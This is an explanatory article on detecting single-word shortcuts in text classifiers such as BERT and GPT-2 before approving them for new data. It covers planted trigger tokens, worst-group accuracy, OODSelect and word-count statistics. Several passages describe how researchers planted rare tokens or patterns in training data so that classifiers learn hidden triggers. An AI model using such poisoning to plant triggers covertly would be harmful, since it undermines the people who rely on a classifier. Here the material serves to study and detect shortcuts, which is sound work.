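# Detecting single-word shortcuts in trained classifiers before approving them for out-of-distribution use

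## What a single-word shortcut is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and websites use them to flag abusive comments or to sort product reviews by how pleased the writer was. Developers seldom write the sorting rules by hand. They collect texts that people have labelled, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers mostly match those labels. This procedure doesn't specify which parts of a text the classifier should use, and sometimes the classifier comes to depend on a single word.

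Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built such a classifier on purpose. They took comments labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement and removed the word "honestly" from all of them. They then added it to none of the neutral comments, a third of the amusement comments, two thirds of the joy comments and all of the excitement comments. On these texts they trained BERT, a language model that developers often adapt into classifiers. The trained classifier correctly labelled 91.4% of new comments that followed the same pattern. When the researchers reversed the pattern, so that every neutral comment contained "honestly" and no excitement comment did, accuracy fell to 20.3%, below the 25% expected from choosing among the four labels at random.

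The algorithm learns from a training set of labelled texts. Developers keep other labelled texts aside as a test set, and the classifier's accuracy is the share of these it labels correctly. The test is in-distribution if both sets come from the same source, usually through a random split of one collection. Data from a systematically different source are out-of-distribution, or OOD. For example, news articles are OOD for a classifier trained on film reviews. The reversed comments are also OOD, but they differ from the training set in only one respect, so the fall in accuracy is easy to interpret.

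Software splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and BERT and related models convert each token into a list of numbers. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take several. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails when the data change. In a single-token shortcut, the presence of one token pushes the classifier toward a label regardless of the rest of the text. "Honestly" is also a planted shortcut: researchers put it into the training data, so they know what a detector should find.

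### Rules that pass the test

The standard account of shortcuts is from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues' *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They treat every classifier as a decision rule that maps inputs to labels, and arrange the possible rules in four sets, each inside the one before. They illustrate this with a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

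| Set of rules | What a rule must do to belong | A rule that gets this far and no further |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All decision rules | Nothing | Answer "star" at the sight of any white pixel |
| Training solutions | Fit the training pictures | Memorise each training picture with its label |
| In-distribution solutions | Also fit new pictures from the same source | Go by location, or by the number of white pixels |
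| Intended solution | Also fit OOD pictures | Go by shape |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on the stars and moons. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once location no longer predicted the label, because it had learned to classify by location.

A larger in-distribution test would not have exposed this. As long as every star sits at the top right or bottom left, the location rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every picture, so they earn the same score on any number of pictures. Separating them takes a picture on which they disagree, such as a moon at the top right, and an in-distribution test set contains none. (Real text collections usually do contain some disagreeing examples, though often too few to move the average much.)

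Calling shape the intended solution is a human decision, because the training pictures fit either rule equally well. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how researchers decide that a correlation is unwanted and found that very few used a formal causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on unseen data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it does harm. The answers can conflict. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated only because the moon drives both, yet a model could predict one from the other reasonably well.

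Whether a text classifier's reliance on a word counts as a shortcut depends largely on where people mean to use the classifier. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that learns from admiring film reviews to treat the name "Spielberg" as praise. This may cause few errors on more reviews from the same site, but the rule is unreliable in news articles, where the name can appear with any sentiment.

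Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good OOD test. The data must differ clearly in distribution from the training data. The task must still have a well-defined right answer, which rules out testing an image classifier on white noise. Most current models should also do poorly on the test. The reversed test sets of Zhou and colleagues do well on all three conditions, at least for the models of their day. Meta's Llama models, which are much larger than BERT, also scored lower, and larger size did not reliably help. On business reviews with "honestly" planted in the same way, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 0.72 to 0.16 on macro F1, a score that weights all labels equally and has a maximum of 1. The 7-billion-parameter version fell only from 0.51 to 0.47. The difficulty condition is useful for building benchmarks that compare many models. It matters less to someone deciding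 about one classifier, since that classifier may fail a test that most models pass.

A decision to approve a classifier ends in a certificate, which is a written finding that people may use the classifier on stated data for a stated purpose. Robustness researchers also use "certificate" for a mathematical proof, for instance that replacing up to three words cannot change a given output. The certificate described here records a judgement on evidence, not a proof. It covers only the data it names, so approval for film reviews does not extend to news.

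### Words, phrases and patterns

Much of the research uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Single words can sway these classifiers. For example, "nobody" sways them toward contradiction. Similarly, "ignore" can sway filters that screen text for malicious instructions. A shortcut may also involve more than one word.

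Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, defined three shortcut patterns and planted each in sentiment and toxicity data, using made-up tokens absent from the original texts. In the single-token pattern, one token indicates label 0 and another indicates label 1. In the token-in-context pattern, those tokens determine the label only if another specific token also appears in the text. In the ordered-pair pattern, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. A search that tests words one at a time can miss the last two patterns, because no single token in them predicts the label on its own.

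The BERT classifiers trained on these data got at least 99.7% right on test texts where only the planted rule could give the answer. On the ordinary test sets, their average accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

Phrases provide more natural examples. Bastings and colleagues point to film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review once it contains something like "3 out of 10", although "3" alone indicates nothing. Haraguchi and colleagues found a previously unreported phrase shortcut in an inference classifier built on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The classifier labeled 61% of the OOD sentence pairs whose hypothesis contained "is always" as "neutral". They also note that a word can be relevant to the task and still be a shortcut. "Good" is a fair reason to call a review positive, but a classifier that relies on "good" alone will misjudge "This movie is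 not good".

Other shortcuts don't depend on any particular word. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied word overlap, the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its own words. The rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts the same when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". On pairs where the rule fails, the four models they tested mostly scored below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object.

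Writing style can work the same way. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments in a formal or casual register, with the register correlated with the emotion label. BERT's accuracy dropped from 89.1% to 30.2% when they reversed the correlation. Checking each word in the vocabulary individually could miss both shortcuts.

### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos and colleagues name two sources of shortcuts. The first is opportunity in the data, where a feature correlates with the label but isn't what the task is about, as grass does with cows in photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides these opportunities by origin. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time on water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Inference data contain many word-level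 and abstract opportunities, partly because paid crowd workers wrote the sentences. In MNLI, a widely used training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it.

A classifier can learn a shortcut from a word that appears in very few training examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, so that the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. They then trained a classifier built on the language model GPT-2. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% when the researchers substituted the "negative" actor's name. On negative reviews, substituting the "positive" actor's name lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier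 misclassified every review that contained the opposite class's actor.

The other source of shortcuts is how the learner combines features. Training rewards a classifier for telling the labels apart, so it can rely on any feature that does this, even one that is only part of what defines the object. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat whose surface has the texture of elephant skin. Standard image networks labelled it an elephant, and the researchers took this as evidence that such networks go by texture and largely ignore shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed shape, texture and colour cues under controlled conditions, instead of setting them against each other in one picture, and found that the networks relied mainly on local shape. The general claim that a classifier may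 settle on part of the evidence does not depend on this example, but the dispute is a good reason to be careful about saying which part.

A classifier can rely on a less reliable feature because it is easier to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They gave small networks a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it less often, then made the shortcut more prominent by scaling it up in the input. With enough scaling, the networks relied on the shortcut. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. The experiments used synthetic data and images, so it is a guess that the results extend to text. If they do, classifiers should tend to rely on single words, because one token is easy to extract, while a writer's mood emerges only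 from many tokens together.

### In the data and in the model

A correlation between a word and a label in the data only makes a shortcut possible. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a shortcut as occurring only when a model bases its decisions on the correlation. Anyone examining a classifier therefore needs different evidence to establish whether the word correlates with the label in the data and whether the trained model uses the word.

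In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined a cue in the data separately from a model's use of it. Their task presents a claim and a reason and asks which of two further statements connects them. In 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contains "not", and choosing that statement is right in 61% of those items. To test BERT, Niven and Kao withheld the claim and the reason. The task then makes no sense, yet BERT's best run still reached 71%, compared with 77% on the full items. They also added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the answer switched, so that words in the statements no longer favoured either answer, and the best run fell to 53%. These results are strong evidence that BERT depended on cues in the wording, but they do not single out "not", and BERT relied on that word less than simpler models did.

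A pattern can be associated with a label in the training data without a classifier trained on that data using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note that the odds of the label "contradiction" in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but that this doesn't establish whether a BERT classifier trained on MNLI uses the word. They picked ten surface patterns associated with a label in MNLI, rewrote examples to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label, and measured how much the classifier's output changed. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Three patterns that pushed BERT toward contradiction had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data. Neither classifier used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio was 10.01.

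Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, had reached a similar conclusion with a different method. A RoBERTa classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70% on a standard inference dataset, so the hypotheses clearly contain cues to the label. They then took examples that a classifier could solve from such cues and edited the premise until the correct label changed. A RoBERTa classifier that saw both sentences predicted the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. They regard cues in a dataset as a warning sign but not proof that a model trained on it ignores the rest of the input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test on more tasks and datasets and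 found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

A word that correlates only weakly with a class can still be a shortcut. In one experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, each actor's name appeared in one in a thousand training reviews, and only 80% of those reviews belonged to the class the name was meant to indicate. The names still lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4 points on reviews of the opposite class.

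## Why overall accuracy does not reveal the shortcut

If a test set is split into groups that don't overlap, overall accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracies on those groups, weighted by each group's share of the inputs. A group that makes up 1% of the inputs can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the classifier gets every input in it wrong. Shortcut words can be that rare. The actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted appeared in at most 1% of the training reviews.

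### A worked example

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of the inputs in a test set, and 95% of those inputs have label 1. Classifier A predicts label 1 whenever the word is present and classifies 92% of the other inputs correctly. Classifier B does not use the shortcut and is 92% accurate whether or not the word is present. A company then uses both classifiers on new data, where the word occurs in 20% of inputs and only 10% of those have label 1.

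| | Test set | In use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs that contain the word | 1% | 20% |
| Share of those with label 1 | 95% | 10% |
| Accuracy of A | 0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 92% = 92.03% | 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 92% = 75.6% |
| Accuracy of B | 92% | 92% |

A scores slightly higher than B on the test and 16.4 points lower in use. (The example assumes that nothing else about the data changes. In practice other things usually do, and both classifiers would lose some accuracy.)

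A's overall accuracy minus B's is p × (c − b), where p is the share of inputs that contain the word, c is the share of those inputs with the shortcut's label, and b is B's accuracy on them. On the test set, A is ahead by 0.03 points, since 0.01 × (95 − 92) = 0.03. In use, A is behind by 16.4 points, since 0.20 × (10 − 92) = −16.4. Whenever c is larger than b on the test set, the shortcut raises the test score, so a developer who picks the classifier with the best score will tend to pick the one with the shortcut.

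With 10,000 test inputs, A's lead is three extra correct answers. The standard error of a 92% score on that many inputs is about 0.27 points, so chance would often determine which of two otherwise unrelated classifiers scored higher. But the expected difference always favors A, and it grows with the word's frequency. A word in 10% of the test inputs would give A a lead of 0.3 points. A larger test set from the same source makes A more certain to score higher. Developers also make this choice many times, between training settings, random seeds and stopping points.

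When a classifier can read the rest of the text so well that b exceeds c, the shortcut lowers its accuracy even on the test set, but training can still produce the shortcut, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They trained a linear classifier to tell the first five handwritten digits from the other five, using features that separate the two classes perfectly. They then added a feature to represent a background colour, which agreed with the label on more than half of the training pictures and on none of the test pictures. The classifier did not need this feature, yet the more closely the feature followed the label in training, the lower the test accuracy fell. They explain the effect mathematically for linear classifiers and also produced it in neural networks on altered image data. It therefore isn't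 safe to assume that a classifier relies only on the intended features, even when they are enough for a perfect score.

### Worst-group accuracy

One remedy is to report accuracy by group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines groups by combining a suspect feature with the label, and both the feature and the label are necessary. Dividing the test inputs of the worked example only by whether they contain the word would make A look good, because A gets 95% right where the word occurs. Dividing by label as well isolates the inputs that contain the word and have label 0. A gets all of these wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

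Sagawa and colleagues treated the negation words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" as the suspect feature in MNLI. They split the examples into six groups, according to which of the three labels each had and whether it contained negation. The smallest group, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. On held-out data, a BERT classifier scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. It got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group, so only held-out data could reveal the weakness. A BERT toxicity classifier had a wider gap, with 92.6% on average and 59.0% on its worst group.

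The researchers also tried a training method called group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. They compared it with standard training on MNLI and on two image tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds, where the suspect feature is the background, and recognising hair colour, where it is gender. These are the test results when they stopped training early:

| Task | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
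| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| Hair colour | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Birds | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A developer who chose by average accuracy would take the standard classifier all three times. On the bird task, they would gain 0.6 points of average accuracy but lose 79 points on the worst group. Selecting by average accuracy doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. When the researchers instead penalised large weights heavily, group DRO gave the better bird classifier on both measures.

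Worst-group accuracy is seriously limited because someone must define the groups first. Sagawa and colleagues could define theirs because earlier researchers had noticed that negation words are associated with the contradiction label in MNLI. A classifier with a shortcut on some other word might do well on all of their six groups.

Checking accuracy separately for every word and label is difficult because many of the groups have few or no examples. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and two labels gives 60,000 groups. In the worked example, a test set of 10,000 inputs has only five that contain the word and have label 0. Five examples are enough to detect a shortcut that makes the classifier get all of them wrong, but not a milder one. A classifier that is 92% accurate on every group would get two or more out of five wrong about 5% of the time. If all 60,000 groups had five examples each, around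 3,000 would have two or more errors by chance.

### Averages over out-of-distribution data

Accuracy on an OOD test set is also an average, so it can hide the shortcut too, although OOD testing seems more direct because it doesn't require anyone to name the word. Suppose the word from the worked example occurs in 1% of the OOD test inputs, and only 10% of those carry label 1. The correlation has reversed completely, yet A still scores 91.18%. Most developers would accept a loss of less than one point as a normal effect of moving to new data. The loss reaches 16.4 points only when the word becomes common.

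Large comparisons of classifiers have made average accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data look reassuring. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy on a probit scale, which stretches the values near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a rising straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and tested on a later reproduction of it, and for 98.4% when the test data were satellite pictures from later years. OOD accuracy was usually lower than in-distribution accuracy, but predictable from it.

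Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. One was Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue slides and the OOD slides come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. In text, *GLUE-X* (2022) found a linear relation overall between in-distribution and OOD performance across language tasks, but the relation was extremely weak for MRPC and QQP, which both test paraphrase recognition.

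*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel et al., 2022) extended the comparison to over 31,000 image networks and 172 pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets. OOD accuracy rose in a clear line with in-distribution accuracy on only some pairs. On others, networks with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy, every network did badly on the OOD data, or the two accuracies were unrelated. However, no pair showed a falling line, and the paper concluded that maximising in-distribution accuracy is still a good way to maximise OOD accuracy.

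The rising line in results like these shows only that the harm from shortcuts doesn't dominate, though many researchers inferred that harmful shortcuts are rare. They reasoned that a harmful shortcut raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so the line would fall if classifiers differed mainly in how much they relied on such shortcuts. But classifiers differ in many other ways. A larger or longer-trained one may classify most inputs better and also rely more on a shortcut, and the general improvement can easily outweigh the harm in an average.

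The choice of models to compare can also hide a trade-off between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 with ten pretrained networks. They retrained the last layer of each one many times, varying the random seed and the length of training, and plotted each network separately. In nearly all cases, OOD accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. When they pooled the ten networks and kept only one length of training, this pattern disappeared and the plot showed a vertical line, like one of Wenzel and colleagues' patterns. They found the inverse pattern, to different extents, on four of five other datasets. For language inference, they cite earlier work on BERT classifiers that differed only in their random seed. These classifiers scored about the same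 on MNLI but very differently on a test set where word overlap is misleading, so a developer could not have used the MNLI score to choose between them.

### OODSelect

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the examples instead of the models. In an invented example of why this matters, three classifiers have in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. They score 80%, 79% and 78% on one half of the OOD data, and 70%, 80% and 90% on the other. Their average OOD accuracies are 75%, 79.5% and 84%, which rise linearly with in-distribution accuracy, even though the classifier with the highest in-distribution accuracy is the worst on the first half.

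Their method, OODSelect, searches for such a part of the OOD data without any information on what the examples contain. The researchers train many classifiers on the same data and record which OOD examples each one gets right. They fix a number of examples, S, and look for the S examples on which accuracy correlates most negatively with in-distribution accuracy. There are far too many subsets to try each one, so they give every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

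corr(x, y(s)) + λ × (S − sum of s)²

Here s is the list of weights, and x and y(s) are the classifiers' probit-transformed accuracies on in-distribution data and on the weighted examples, respectively. The second term keeps the sum of the weights close to S, and λ controls how strictly. The correlation is Pearson's, which ranges from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising line.

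They applied this to seven OOD test sets, with between 710 and 4,200 classifiers for each. One of the seven, CivilComments, is a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, and its OOD data differ in which demographic groups the comments mention. It is the only text dataset, and its 710 classifiers included versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each test set, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. For comparison, it also gives two subsets of the same size, one chosen at random and one made up of the examples the classifiers got wrong most often.

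| OOD test set | Classifiers | Size of subset | Correlation on the OODSelect subset | Same, using ranks only | Correlation on a random subset | Correlation on the most misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CivilComments | 710 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
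| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 4,200 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 2,980 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS (objects in sketches) | 2,804 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

On CivilComments, the correlation is 0.98 over all 52,823 OOD comments but −0.96 on a subset containing nearly half of them. The next subset size the researchers tried was 50,000 comments, where the correlation was again 0.98.

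A random subset keeps the positive correlation, so taking fewer examples doesn't cause the reversal. Nor does OODSelect merely collect difficult inputs on CivilComments, since the 25,000 comments that the classifiers misclassified most often show a correlation of 0.98. This comparison is less informative for small subsets. The correlation on the most misclassified comments is 0.00 at every size up to 5,000, probably because nearly all the classifiers got nearly all of them wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the pictures that least resemble the training data, and the correlation usually stayed positive.

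The rank column uses only the order of the classifiers, so a few extreme ones cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues write that this check for outliers leaves their conclusions unchanged. That is fair for CivilComments and the chest X-rays, but for PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation at these sizes is positive. Their conference abstract says that the rising line "can be" an artifact of aggregation, which is better wording than the preprint's "is often".

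### Whether a search would always find a bad subset

One objection is that the method is bound to succeed, because there are so many ways to choose 25,000 comments out of 52,823. Even if the classifiers' right and wrong answers were random, the classifiers with low test scores would happen to do better than the others on some comments, and a search could collect those comments.

Such a coincidence would not carry over to other classifiers, so the researchers divided the classifiers at random to test for it. They used 60% to choose the examples, 20% to choose among configurations of the method, and the last 20% to measure the reported correlations. For CivilComments, that left about 140 classifiers with no part in choosing the comments. Some subsets failed this test. On Terra Incognita, the 50 pictures that OODSelect chose gave a correlation of 0.40 on the held-out classifiers, and on hospital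 4 a subset of 2,500 slides gave 0.07. The subsets of different sizes also overlap more than random ones would, even though OODSelect chose them independently.

A random split still puts closely related models on both sides, such as a 50-layer and a 152-layer version of the same network. The researchers therefore repeated the test, keeping each family of architectures entirely on one side. The correlations weakened, but the conclusions held. They illustrate this with the chest X-rays, which show the strongest reversal of all their datasets, so it is less clear how well the other results would hold.

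Testing on held-out classifiers cannot rule out wrong labels. If a toxic comment is labelled "not toxic", better classifiers will be marked wrong on it more often, even if they had no part in the search. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, faced this problem when they assembled 1,000 pictures on which accuracy fell by about 20 points as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%. They kept only pictures that a separate, stronger model labelled correctly, and accuracy still fell, so wrong labels are not the only possible cause. The decline disappeared in networks pretrained on larger datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues instead rely on the comparison with the most misclassified examples, which is a weaker safeguard because it doesn't check individual labels. People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, so some of the CivilComments result may come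 from the labels.

A subset of 25,000 comments that shows a reversal may also contain many comments on which the shortcut does no harm. Suppose that 1,000 comments show a reversal, and someone adds 9,000 that every classifier gets right. The accuracies on the larger set differ less, but they stay in the same order and along nearly the same line, so the correlation hardly changes. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better-scoring classifiers lose. In the invented case above, a loss of two points produced a perfect falling line. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. That range refers to average accuracy over the whole subset, so it doesn't mean that the model fails on each of those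 inputs.

The researchers acknowledge that a subset with a negative correlation may not exist for a given dataset, and that very small ones, as in PACS, may be too noisy to use. Finding out what the selected examples have in common is also hard. For the chest X-rays, they consulted clinical records and found that a category of lung-lining conditions was more common in the subset than in the full set (68% against 61%). For three of the image datasets, they had language models propose descriptions, but the results were inconsistent. They do not describe the CivilComments subset, so readers can't tell from this work whether single words explain it.

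OODSelect requires labels for the OOD examples and hundreds of classifiers trained on the same data, and someone approving one classifier will seldom have both. However, the researchers have published their subsets, so a developer who trains a toxicity classifier on CivilComments can measure its accuracy on those 25,000 comments separately. Low accuracy there would be a good reason to look for a shortcut, though the developer would still have to find the word.

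## Finding suspect words and phrases in the training data

A developer can start looking for shortcut words before training a classifier, by counting how often each word in the training set appears with each label. A word that appears with one label more often than chance would explain is a suspect. Unlike measuring worst-group accuracy, this doesn't require anyone to guess the word in advance. But the counts can't show that a classifier uses a suspect word, so the developer still has to test for that.

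### How collecting texts ties words to labels

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, modelled how a word can become correlated with a label through the way people collect texts. Suppose that, among all the texts people might write, a word appears equally often with label 0 and label 1. Someone building a dataset draws a text at random. If it contains the word and has label 0, they reject it with probability r and draw again. They keep every other text. The model imitates the result of habits such as rarely thinking of "amazing" when writing a negative review. (Gardner and colleagues don't offer it as an account of how people think.)

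Half of the texts that contain the word have label 1, and the collector keeps all of these. The other half have label 0, and the collector keeps a fraction 1 − r of them. Among the texts that remain, the share with label 1 is

½ / (½ + ½ × (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

The share is 50% with no rejection, 52.6% when r is 0.1, 66.7% when r is 0.5, and 100% when r is 1.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A collector with the same habits who gathers ten times as many texts will get the same share on average, with less random variation. More data therefore makes the correlation easier to detect but no weaker. Hiring more collectors helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not with habits they share, for instance because they all read the same instructions.

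### Testing each word

To separate such correlations from chance, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-statistic for each word and label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. With three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. The denominator is the standard error of the share, so z measures how many standard errors p̂ is from p₀.

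In a vocabulary of 28,000 words, hundreds would pass a conventional 1% threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of tests. Each word must then reach a result that chance would produce once in 2.8 million tries, a z of about 5.0.

In a hypothetical example, word A appears 900 times, 380 of them with the label "contradiction" and 260 with each of the other two labels. Word B appears nine times, six with one label, two with another and one with the third.

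| | Word A | Word B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appearances | 900 | 9 |
| Share with "contradiction" | 42.2% | 66.7% |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.34 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Conditional entropy of the label | 1.56 bits | 1.22 bits |
| z | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Passes the threshold of 5.0 | Yes | No |

Before the z-test, researchers looked for suspect words using pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio of p̂ to the label's overall share. Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the label is when the word is present. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the labels, where p is each label's share of the word's appearances. With three labels, it ranges from 0, when the word always appears with the same label, to 1.58 bits, when it appears equally often with all three. *LoRA Users Beware* (Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) defines a spurious token as one whose conditional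 entropy is far below that of other tokens.

Both of these measures make word B look more suspicious than word A. But six out of nine is weak evidence. Chance alone gives six or more about 4% of the time, so a thousand words that each appear nine times would include around 42 like word B. People who use these measures therefore leave out rare words. Mateos Salles and colleagues, for example, dropped tokens that appeared in fewer than 50 texts. The z-test needs no such cutoff because it already takes the count into account. This is the share of appearances with one label that a word needs to pass:

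| Appearances | Share needed, if 33.3% is expected |
| --- | --- |
| 13 | 98.7% |
| 100 | 56.9% |
| 1,000 | 40.8% |
| 10,000 | 35.7% |
| 100,000 | 34.1% |

A very common word can pass with a tilt of less than one point. Gardner and colleagues saw this when they applied the test to SNLI, an inference dataset with three labels. Far more words passed than earlier analyses based on mutual information had suggested, including many ordinary ones. The words with the highest z were "for" and "to" for the "neutral" label and "there" for "entailment". They counted a word twice if it appeared twice in one example, which exaggerates z for common words because both appearances share a label. Many fewer words passed in a random 24% of the same data, although the collectors' habits were the same. The number of words that pass is therefore a poor measure of how biased a dataset is.

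A word that appears 12 times or fewer cannot pass the z threshold. This is a serious gap because classifiers can learn from rare words, as they did from actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in 0.1% of the training reviews. In a set of 25,000 reviews, such a name would appear in 25, and if 20 of those were positive, z would be only 3.0, which is too low to pass.

Image classifiers can learn a shortcut from even fewer examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training pictures of one class and measured how often adding it to a test picture noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class. With some patterns, one to three altered pictures in a training set of 50,000 or more clearly increased this rate, while accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed. Patterns spread over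 the whole picture were generally easier to learn than small marks in a corner, so it's unclear how well the result carries over to a single word in a long text. Still, a low z for a rare word doesn't show that the word is harmless.

The order of the list also matters if someone will read only the top of it. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, looked for numerical ratings in film reviews. They confirmed that their BERT classifier used the ratings by replacing each one with ten minus its value, which changed the predicted label of 34% of test reviews. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five tokens with the highest pointwise mutual information in the training data. Ratings appeared in the top ten by z-score, but not in the top five. This is only one dataset, but the result fits how the measures work, since the z-test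 tends to rank common words with a weak association with a label higher, while mutual information favours rarer words with a strong association. It would be sensible to read both lists, with a minimum word count for the mutual information list.

### Listing phrases

Counting single words won't find phrases such as "is always" unless the words in them are individually suspicious. Developers usually find such phrases by counting n-grams, sequences of n neighbouring words or characters. A 200-word text contains 199 word pairs and 198 triples, and most longer sequences appear only once in a dataset, so developers usually discard the rare ones. Testing more candidates reduces sensitivity only slightly, since the Bonferroni threshold rises from about 5.0 for 28,000 words to 5.6 for a million phrases.

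Counting n-grams gives "3 out of 10" and "2 out of 10" separate totals. Grammar induction can combine them. A program finds sequences that recur in the data, replaces each with a symbol and searches the shortened texts again, which builds longer phrases out of shorter ones. Some versions also group words that appear in the same contexts to produce patterns with a slot, such as "[number] out of 10". The developer can then count and test each pattern as if it were a single word. A language model can also propose patterns after reading examples.

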